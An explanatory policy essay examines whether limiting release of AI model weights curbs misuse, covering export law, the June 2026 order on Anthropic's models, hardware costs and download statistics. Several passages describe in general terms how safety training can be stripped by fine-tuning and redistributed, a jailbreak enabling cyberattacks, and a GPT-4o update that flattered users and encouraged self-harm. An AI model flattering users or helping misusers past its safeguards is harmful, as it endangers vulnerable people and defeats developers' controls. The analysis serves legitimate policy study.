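# Can restricting the publication of AI model weights reduce misuse when capable models are already available?

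## What would be restricted, and what would count as reducing misuse?

A trained AI model is stored as a set of large files full of numbers called weights. Training sets their values by running the model through an enormous number of examples, and the weights then determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Anyone with the files and enough computing hardware can run the model.

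The developer of a closed model keeps the model's files, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface (API) run by the developer or a partner. Open-weight models are put online, where anyone can download, run and change them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models among the most capable of these: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others can run on a personal device. People often call them "open source", which overstates how much their developers share. Many releases leave out the training data or the full code, so an outsider can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

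Governments are weighing limits on which further models developers may publish, export or host. The aim here is to reduce misuse, meaning deliberate use of a model to do harm, such as cyberattacks, fraud, sexual abuse imagery or weapons development. The issue became urgent in Washington in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best US models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing US research.

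### Why publication is final

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterward. As the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a 2024 report, a hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but everyone who has downloaded the files still has them and can pass them on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it.

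*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have released a corrected version, but users would have had to choose to switch to it.

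The two possible mistakes therefore differ in how easily they can be reversed. A government or company that wrongly holds a model back loses the benefits of openness for a while, but can still publish later. One that wrongly publishes cannot undo the release by taking the model down. This is a reason for care before release, but not for any particular length of delay. A published model also does not necessarily reach everyone. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much harder to get when services stop offering it, and what a restriction can do depends heavily on whether many people hold the model or a determined person can merely obtain it.

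### What the developer gives up

With a closed model, most safeguards run on the developer's servers, between the user and the weights. Filters check requests and answers and block harmful ones. Staff and software monitor use for patterns of abuse. The developer can also verify customers' identities, ban accounts, limit how fast they send requests, quickly fix a fault for all users, or withdraw the model. When people run the weights on their own machines, the developer loses all these controls. It can supply a filter with the weights, but users decide whether to turn it on.

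Two kinds of protection come with the weights. One is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Others can remove it by training the model further. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough such training will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them laborious. The safeguards also need to be removed only once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it, after which people with no particular skill can download the altered version.

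The other protection is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate what a model never learned. But a user can still give the model the missing information. Casper and colleagues say filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for general behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

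Closed models can also be misused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that users can sometimes get harmful answers out of well-protected systems. The AI company Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to such "jailbreaks" is probably not possible for any provider at present. Anthropic relied instead on making jailbreaks narrow or expensive and on catching them quickly, and it kept customer data for 30 days partly for that purpose. Publishing a model's weights permanently removes the developer's chance to notice misuse and stop it.

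### Two kinds of restriction

An export-style restriction requires a licence or registration before anyone transfers weights, or access to a model, to certain countries or persons. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within the country, including to any foreign person anywhere, even its own employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The department had often sent private letters of this type about chip sales to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal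 Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes one covering every foreign national as unprecedented. The German broadcaster DW reported that the department lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

Both models were closed, and the order amounted to a recall only because people used them through a service Anthropic ran. If Anthropic had published the weights the day before, it would have had no comparable way to cut off access.

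An access-style restriction sets conditions on who may download or use a model, through identity checks, staged release, or use only through a service. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, the company released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the model's potential for harmful as well as useful work. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. No government ordered this, though NTIA had listed mandatory staged release among the options available to a government.

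Either kind of rule must define which models it covers, and size is a poor criterion. The 2023 US executive order that led to the NTIA report defined the models it addressed partly by their having "tens of billions of parameters" (weights). NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the company's older 70-billion-parameter model on several tests. People who make synthetic child abuse imagery use image generators with well under 10 billion parameters, so a threshold in the tens of billions would have completely missed one of the best-documented forms of misuse.

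### The two claims

The argument for restriction is that if fewer people have access to a model, there should be less harm, even if a few malicious users still get it. Harm requires someone with both the wish and the means to cause it, and publishing the weights gives the means to everyone at once, with no way to exclude particular users. For biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill a great many people, even a modest cut in the number of capable attackers may justify large sacrifices. Proponents told NTIA that withholding models trained on biological data could make such weapons harder to design and produce. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that capable models may help attackers turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defence takes years. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), government bodies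 in Britain and the United States have acknowledged that restricting the release of frontier weights is one of the strongest safeguards.

Opponents reply that a restriction binds only developers whom the government can reach. If somebody else publishes a model that serves a would-be misuser about as well (a substitute), the restriction burdens honest users without hindering the misuser. NTIA conceded in 2024 that the risks persist whatever the United States does if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them. That condition now holds, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability.

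By August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed an open letter along these lines, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers and that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. Many of them make money from open models, by building on them or selling the computing power to run them, just as Anthropic makes money from closed ones. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban on open weights. He thinks that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to reduce misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

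Supporters and sceptics of restrictions are partly answering different questions. A sceptical article in Just Security from August 2026 argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once people all over the world are releasing and adapting models. By success, it means deciding which country leads in AI. For someone worried about a ransomware gang next spring, gaining time may be the main purpose of a restriction. Even if a capability eventually reaches everyone, fewer people could well have it next spring if a developer withheld the weights.

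### Marginal risk

Judging a particular release requires estimating its marginal risk, which is the harm that publishing the model adds beyond what other models and tools already allow. NTIA based its report of 30 July 2024 on this idea, writing in response to President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions together:

1. The risk is greater with published weights than with a comparable closed model.
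2. It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from ordinary technology such as search engines.
3. It comes from future models, over and above those whose weights are already widely available.

Publishing the weights of a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails would fail the first condition if closed chatbots write them equally well for anyone who asks, and the third if last year's open-weight models do. Publishing the weights of a model that finds software flaws no public tool can find would meet all three conditions if the developer could have blocked such requests on its own servers.

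The third condition is the hardest for any restriction adopted now to meet, because so many capable models are already in circulation. NTIA warned against treating it as permission to release more, since the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. The baseline also shifts as new models are released. Tse and colleagues observe that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even if each looks acceptable on its own. A regulator who compares each model only with the one before might approve a series of releases whose total increase in risk it would have rejected in a single step.

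It is also hard to show in time that a restriction is justified. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence may arrive only after the release that the restriction should have stopped. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at that time or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict the systems then available, but to monitor risks by collecting evidence, comparing it with set thresholds and acting when a model crossed them. It also advised tracking how long open-weight models took to match closed ones, because a restriction works best before a capability has appeared in any open-weight model.

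That advice is out of date, because it concerned the models of mid-2024 and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The test is still in use. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive checks for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, with standard evaluation for those that match them and lighter measures for those well below. They say a developer should judge a model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do after modifying it. They also report that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools, so many confident statements about marginal risk, on either side, have little evidence behind them.

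### Four kinds of success

A restriction can prevent a harm, delay it, or reduce the number of people able to cause it. It can also make the harm more difficult to cause, by requiring more money, skill or time, or by increasing the risk of getting caught. Advocates and critics often switch between these effects without saying so, and a restriction may well achieve one but not the others.

Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 delayed public access to the model but set no lasting limit on who could have it, since the release ended in full publication. Whether the delay prevented any misuse depends on what the security partners fixed in the meantime. If they fixed nothing, the same attacks became possible weeks or months later.

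The June 2026 order briefly stopped all customers from using two models. Anthropic said that the flaws found in the government's demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws too. If so, the order prevented little or no misuse. But Anthropic had an interest in saying this, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was right.

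Tamper-resistant safeguards make removal more expensive for the first team that tries it, but if that team shares its result, everyone else can simply download it. The need for hardware is harder to remove. Running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from them to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. Withholding such a model keeps it from relatively few potential attackers, who are also the best placed to find or build a substitute.

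How much a restriction helps depends on the type of harm. Suppose it cuts the number of people able to misuse a capability from ten thousand to one hundred. Losses from fraud might fall by about 99% if each offender causes similar losses. But one competent and determined person among the remaining hundred is enough to release a pandemic virus.

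## What is the difference between an available model and a widely distributed one?

President Biden's executive order told NTIA to study models whose weights were "widely available", a phrase with no agreed definition. In its February 2024 request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency asked whether to define the phrase by level of distribution. It suggested 10,000 entities, 1 million entities or open publication as possible thresholds. Respondents disagreed about whether the number of entities holding the weights matters at all.

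Castro (2024), of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, favoured a test from US tax law and rejected any count of downloads. Under that law, a tax-exempt organisation's documents are widely available if it tells people where to find them and anyone can download an exact copy, free and without special equipment. By this standard, a model on a public web page is widely available even before anyone downloads it. So is a model behind a request form, if the site approves every request automatically.

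Microsoft (2024) said that breadth of distribution matters, mainly because it affects how likely a harm is. A developer worried about breadth can release a model in phases and deal with unexpected problems while there are still few users. But Microsoft made an exception for the gravest capabilities, such as serious help with biological or nuclear weapons. Their possible damage may be so large that breadth should not change the government's response, and the capability itself could trigger licensing or export restrictions.

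Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used site for sharing models, pointed out that weights can be available to people who have neither the computing power nor the skill to use them. In its view, how quickly an AI system spreads depends on whether the weights are available, how expensive and difficult the model is to run, whether someone offers it as a product or API, and how many people have heard of it.

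NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a model's weights as widely available once someone has released them openly to the public, by download or other means. The definition sets no numerical threshold. It is a sensible way to decide which models a rule covers, since a developer can tell in advance whether the rule will apply, but it is a poor guide to how many people could misuse a model.

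A model is available if a determined person can obtain it, and widely distributed if many people hold it and can run and use it. On 4 September 2026, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 and IFM published those of K2-Horizon-375B. In the first month, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, recorded 410,100 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 1,200 of K2-Horizon. Both models are available, but only GLM-5.3 could be called widely distributed.

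The distinction affects the test of marginal risk. One of NTIA's three conditions compares future models with those whose weights are already widely available. If "widely available" just means that the files are online, a model that hardly anybody runs can count as a reason not to restrict a popular one.

### From a public file to a harmful use

Someone who wants to misuse a published model must know that it exists and suits their purpose, find a copy, and have either hardware that can run it or a host that will run it for them. They also need the skill to set it up and a version that complies with harmful requests, since developers usually train their models to refuse them.

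Modest losses at each step compound. If half of all would-be misusers got past each step, independently of the others, only about 3% would get past all five (0.5^5). Nobody knows the real proportions, and the steps are certainly not independent. A good programmer with some money can probably get past all of them, while a novice may fail at three. The people who drop out will therefore tend to be less capable, and even if only 3% remained, they could do much more than 3% of the harm.

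Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, similarly distinguish between releasing a model and making it accessible. They divide access into three parts. Resourcing is the hardware and money a user needs. Technical usability covers software, interfaces and skill. Utility is whether the model does what the user wants, for example in the user's own language. A fully open model can still be out of reach for most people.

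The least technical users depend heavily on interfaces. A chat window lets people with no programming experience use a model, whether they are doctors or criminals. Solaiman and colleagues cite apps that use image generators to make sexual deepfakes, which have been used both by and against minors. The apps depended on existing generators, but made them usable by people who would never have installed one themselves.

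Interfaces also explain why a closed model can reach more people than an open-weight one. Anyone with a browser can use most popular models through a free web page, with some limits. The developer of a closed model can monitor those users and block them, but the model may well reach more would-be misusers than an open-weight model that needs a server.

Finding a copy is usually the easiest step. Most open models are on Hugging Face, and xAI released its Grok model by posting a file-sharing link on the social network X. Solaiman and colleagues mention people sharing models on USB sticks. Removing a model from the main sites makes it harder to find mainly for people who don't know where else to look.

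### Which users the hardware shuts out

Hardware is the one step that can be worked out with simple arithmetic. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but a technique called quantisation rounds the numbers so that each takes only 8 or 4 bits. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes (GB) for its weights, and one with 1 trillion needs about 500 GB.

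Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes roughly 20% more memory than its weights alone, and long inputs can add more. They priced Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip with 141 GB of memory, at about $32,000 in early 2025. The table uses these figures, and its largest example is the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026), a collection on Hugging Face.

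| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Memory to run | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | about 5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 106 billion | 53 GB | about 64 GB | A computer with unusually large memory |
| 405 billion | 203 GB | about 243 GB | 2 H200 chips, $64,000 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | about 600 GB | 5 H200 chips, $160,000 |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | about 1,680 GB | 12 H200 chips, $384,000 |

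The prices leave out electricity, staff and the servers that house the chips. Quantisation can make a model's answers worse, so the version that fits on a laptop may be weaker than the one evaluators tested.

Almost anyone with a recent computer can run an 8-billion-parameter model. Almost no private individuals own the hardware needed to run a trillion-parameter model, but companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminal groups can. Mid-sized models are becoming easier to run on personal computers. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, called it impracticable to run the largest models on consumer hardware. That is still true of the very largest, but in July 2025 the programmer Willison (2025) was running a version of GLM-4.5 Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on a personal laptop.

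People who cannot afford to buy the chips can rent them by the hour from a cloud company, but they still need the skill to set up the model. Paid hosting removes the need for that skill too. The host runs the model on its own chips, and customers send requests over the internet and pay for the output by the token (a piece of a word). Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the chips needed to run DeepSeek v3 at 8 bits cost at least $256,000. Through an API, a million tokens of its output, equivalent to several novels, cost $1.10.

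Prices for newer open models are also low. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn review, lists GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. Customers also don't depend on one supplier, since a model catalogue on Hugging Face listed 19 companies that run open models for them.

Hosting restores some of the control that publication removed. A host can see requests, block them and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can, although it may choose not to. Because a trillion-parameter model needs so much hardware, most people who use one must go through a company that could refuse them, whereas people can use an 8-billion-parameter model without anyone's permission.

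### How concentrated downloads and use are

Hugging Face now holds more than 3 million public models, but most are rarely downloaded. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads each. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the company's figures for January to August, reports that 1.5% of model pages accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

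Estimates differ on how many models account for about half of Hugging Face downloads. Hugging Face attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most popular models. Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gives the same percentage for 2,875 models, which suggests that someone mixed up two counts. Either number is a tiny fraction of the models on the site. Downloads are also concentrated within the 3,000 most-downloaded models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that, in a July 2026 snapshot, ten of them accounted for 24.8% of the group's downloads and a hundred for 53.4%.

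However, we can learn little about dangerous models from these totals. The most downloaded model in Friedman's snapshot, with 255.4 million downloads, was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that search software uses to compare sentences. Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, according to the AI Wire. Most of them would be of little concern to a regulator worried about hacking or biological weapons.

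Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. Automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, which inflates the count, especially for small models. *AI Trends 2026-07* lists 2.45 million downloads for Kimi K3. If each download came from a different person who had bought the 12 chips in the table, those people would have spent more than $900 billion on chips. Most of the downloads must have another explanation, such as repeated fetching, partial downloads or people who rent chips. On the other hand, a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, none of whom appear in the count.

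Figures for hosted use therefore differ from those for downloads. No model released in 2026 had made the top 25 by downloads in Hugging Face's mid-year analysis. Yet on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models, the six most popular models in mid-2026 all came from Chinese developers such as Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.AI, as 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Open models also handled nearly a third of the AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps. People seem to get large new models mainly through hosts and small older ones through downloads.

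A model's size affects its downloads less than hardware costs might suggest. Hugging Face quotes a comparison of the ten most popular models in each size class, in which the typical model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the typical model with over 100 billion. Small models dominate total downloads partly because there are many more of them.

Distribution is also concentrated. *The ATOM Report* (2026) describes Hugging Face as the primary destination for open models. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* reports that 50 publishers account for about 80% of the site's downloads. If Hugging Face removed a model, far fewer people would come across it. Solaiman and colleagues accept that removal can limit malicious users' access, even though existing copies remain.

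### Does availability make a restriction pointless?

Critics of restrictions often argue that a capable model is already available, so restricting it or a similar one achieves nothing. This is a good argument about determined and skilled people. Someone who can rent chips, follow technical instructions and remove a model's refusals needs only one copy, so it makes no difference to them how widely the model is distributed. Hugging Face told NTIA that governments do not need open-weight models, since they would probably prefer to build their own.

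The argument is much weaker for harms that many people cause with little effort. A teenager who would use a deepfake app may never install an image generator, and a small-time fraudster may use only the first tool that turns up in a search. If a restriction removes the easy option and leaves only one that takes a weekend of work, some of these people will give up. How many give up, and for which crimes, depends on who the misusers are, not just on whether a copy exists somewhere on the internet.

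When one successful misuse could be catastrophic, as with a pandemic virus, a regulator can take much less comfort in a model being obscure or hard to run.

The main reply is that only one person has to do the hard work. A skilled user can compress a model to fit on cheaper hardware, remove its refusals, bundle it with a simple installer and advertise the result. Each of these spares later users one of the five steps. If the skilled user hosts the model on a website, customers need only a browser.

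Legitimate packaging of models already happens on a large scale. Individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models now have considerable influence on what typical users can run, according to Hugging Face's spring review. One of them, Unsloth, publishes compressed models that are ready to use or train further. In August 2026 it was the third-largest source of derived models on the site, behind Alibaba's Qwen and Google, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. Packaging can also be very quick. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, supported Kimi K3 on the day of its release. If a restriction relies on models being awkward to use, someone may make them convenient within days.

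I expect this reply to succeed nearly always for small models, because little in the arithmetic counts against it.

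## Do export rules reach published weights, and may a government forbid publication?

US export law exempts material that is open to the public. The developer of a published model therefore needed no export licence to release the weights, and someone in the United States who strips out the model's refusals normally needs none to upload the result, even though people almost everywhere can then download it. If the developer had kept the weights private and sent them to a single customer in Beijing, it might well have needed a licence.

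### How the rules treat a file

The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian goods, software and know-how that may also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. An exporter first establishes whether the regulations apply to the item. They cover most things that are in the United States or come from there, and some foreign products made with US technology. If they apply, the exporter looks for the item on a control list, where each entry has a code and a stated reason for control. The exporter then considers where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The answers determine whether the export needs a licence and whether an exception applies.

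The same steps apply to software. In a client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that an export includes sending code out of the country or making software available for download abroad. An export can also happen inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, the rules treat this as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a "deemed export".

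The bureau has treated remote use differently. It advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules do not cover renting out computing power over the internet. According to the same alert, it has also long held that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners remotely use commercial software on a US server, provided they cannot download the software or receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. On that view, a company does not export a closed model by letting someone in Paris chat with it on a server in Virginia.

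US export regulations do not apply to "published" software or technology, even though uploading weights to a public website resembles exporting them to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* defines published material as unclassified material that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Its examples include open subscriptions, public libraries and conferences. The most relevant example for weights is posting on internet sites that the public can visit, which is quoted in SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guidance page from a US national laboratory. A developer who has published a model therefore does not need to check whether it is on the control list.

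Under the condition about further dissemination, a developer that gives its weights to twenty vetted security companies, on the promise that they will not pass them on, has not published them. If some of those companies are foreign, the developer has made exports, and a licence requirement could apply to each. Oddly, if a US company released a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, export controls could apply during the cautious stage but not after it had released the weights to everyone.

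The Commerce Department wrote the exemption for published material and has limited it before. Some encryption software stays under the regulations after publication unless its source code is public too. In 2020 the department kept control of certain files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Those files are a close precedent for weights, because most people want either one for what a machine can do with it. The department could try to write a similar exception for powerful models. The main obstacle would be the constitutional protection of speech.

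### Foreign availability

US export law has its own version of the argument that a restriction is pointless if somebody else supplies the same thing. The Bureau of Industry and Security must assess four criteria before the government can find "foreign availability":

- The country concerned can in fact obtain the item, by making it or by getting it from a third country.
- The item comes from a source outside the United States.
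- There is enough of it to make the control ineffective.
- Its quality is comparable.

The bureau combines its own data with evidence from the Defense and State Departments, technical advisory committees and industry. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the bureau then recommends whichever finding the evidence supports, and the Secretary of Commerce decides. If the finding is positive, the Commerce Department normally drops the licence requirement. The President can keep the requirement on national security grounds while negotiating with the supplying countries to end the supply.

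Suppose a US developer cited Kimi K3 to argue against a control on its own model. Kimi K3 is Chinese and anyone can download it, so it meets the first two criteria. Quantity can be an obstacle with machine tools, if the only foreign factory makes fifty a year, but people can copy a file without limit. The dispute would therefore be about quality. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimates, the foreign availability argument is strong against a control on last year's models but weak against a control on this month's best model.

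The foreign availability test also looks at availability by country, because it was written for controls meant to keep technology from rival governments, and a government needs only one supplier. It does not measure how many people in a country have the item or could run it. Most small-time fraudsters may be unable to get or run a model that a foreign ministry can easily obtain, so a finding of foreign availability is of little help in judging whether a restriction would reduce fraud.

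The formal procedure covers controls that the government imposes for national security reasons. Commerce instead cited "regional stability" for the control on weights it introduced in 2025, so developers probably could not have used the procedure against it. But the reasoning behind the procedure also appears in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the current regulations. The Act states as policy that controls by one country are generally less effective when the items are widely available from other countries.

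### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the first US export control written for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could have used an exception if they met security conditions. The bureau would have refused licences for most other recipients by default.

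The rule covered weights because a rival can often read about a model's design or work it out, but cannot produce the weights without thousands of advanced chips. Its drafters also worried that a thief, such as a terrorist group, might keep the model's full capabilities for ever after obtaining the weights once. The rule governed where the weights could be held, but customers abroad could still use the model through an API without a new licence.

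The entry also covered the weights of closed models above the threshold that developers outside the United States trained on chips that US rules control. In principle this included Chinese developers using US chips, although they would have had little reason to comply.

The entry did not apply to published weights. The bureau said it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". The benefits it mentioned included safety research by small groups and some of the best translation software, which small companies had built on open models. Users could also train a published model further, up to a limit, without bringing it under the entry.

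The bureau used the foreign availability argument twice. It set the threshold at 10^26 partly because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would be ineffective. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, reasoning that anyone planning an attack would download the open model and have no incentive to steal a weaker closed one.

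The entry's text does this slightly differently from the bureau's explanation. A closed model is exempt if training it took fewer operations than are needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. Capability here means combined performance on widely used benchmarks. Suppose the best published model performs like one that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would then need no licence, although it exceeds the original threshold. The limit on further training of published models would also rise, to 7.5 × 10^25 operations, because it was the higher of 2 × 10^25 and a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model.

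The control would thus have loosened automatically as open models improved, and covered only closed models that were ahead of them. This resembles NTIA's test of marginal risk, expressed as a number that a company can check. But the number of operations is an imperfect measure of capability. If an efficient developer published an excellent model that took only 8 × 10^25 operations, a less efficient competitor that used 2 × 10^26 on a weaker closed model could still need a licence. Average benchmark scores can cause the opposite error. An open model might match a closed one on average but be far worse at finding software flaws, and its publication would still help to free the closed model from control.

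The rule also gave developers a reason to publish. A US developer that wanted to send the weights of a powerful closed model to an Indian company needed a licence, which the government would probably refuse. It needed no licence to publish the weights online, where the Indian company could download them. Few companies would give away a model worth billions of dollars just to avoid the licence requirement. But for a company that was undecided, the rule made publishing the weights, which can't be undone, easier than sending them privately.

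Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule and noted that the government had never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rescission removes 4E091 itself.

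The new rule mainly concerns chips. It applies a licence requirement to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power, even if the chips never enter China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips, while running Kimi K3 takes about 12. The threshold is therefore aimed at organisations that train large models or serve them to many customers, and a small group running a downloaded model would fall far below it.

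### The June 2026 order

Nobody was enforcing the entry for weights, but Commerce soon restricted a model without it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. A researcher at Amazon then found a jailbreak that might let attackers use the model for cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the process that followed inside the administration as frenzied. On 12 June, Commerce told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

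Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. It also objected that the same jailbreak worked on models that had been on the market for months. This is an argument from substitutes, applied to closed models. It would not address a government's concern that Fable 5 could do much more damage than those older models once its safeguards had failed.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Anthropic's weights had not left the country, and the bureau had long held that using software on a US server is not an export if the user cannot download it. The order makes more sense if giving a foreigner access to a model is like showing them controlled technology, which is a "deemed export" even inside the United States. Under this reading, a question typed by a French student in Boston would count as an export to France. Reddie notes that lawyers dispute whether existing law supports this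 reading, and that shutting off access may have served a political purpose.

The department eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June, news emerged of a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An attached list named these partners, which were major US companies and government agencies. The department no longer required a licence for those organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign staff. This replaced a rule based on nationality with one based on membership of a list, which is much closer to an access-style restriction. The letter did not ease the rule for Fable 5, the model meant for the public.

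The department lifted the remaining controls by about 3 July, after the agreement with Anthropic described earlier. No court had ruled on its authority to impose them, so it could use that power again, and developers still do not know the power's limits.

The department could in principle send a similar letter to a developer that was about to publish its weights. Until publication the files are private, and the department can demand a licence for exporting them. The developer might argue that uploading the files to a public site publishes them, which takes them outside the regulations. The department could reply that it had imposed the requirement before the upload. Once the upload is complete, this dispute hardly matters for misuse, because the department could punish the developer but could not recall the files. As Khawam puts it, export controls can still work after publication only at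 the right chokepoints.

### China's proposal

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the supply depends more on Chinese export rules than on American ones. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. It would add 40 entries, 23 of them in AI. The AI entries range from advanced large models to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to Chan (2026) in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. The word "implements" in that headline is premature, because the ministries were still asking for comments. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes the measures as proposals that could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies.

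*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, counts 14 additions to the catalogue's prohibited list and 26 to its restricted list. The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or critical information systems. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that the revision would prevent the outflow of core technologies. That is a different aim from preventing misuse, although officials also cited "misuse and abuse" of technology as a concern.

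Like the 2025 US rule, China's draft controls distinguish between handing over a technology and letting people use it. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some digital services would fall outside the controls on large models. A foreign customer could therefore use a Chinese model online without this counting as an export. Deploying a listed model abroad would count as an export, so the controls would affect Chinese companies that want to run their models in foreign data centres.

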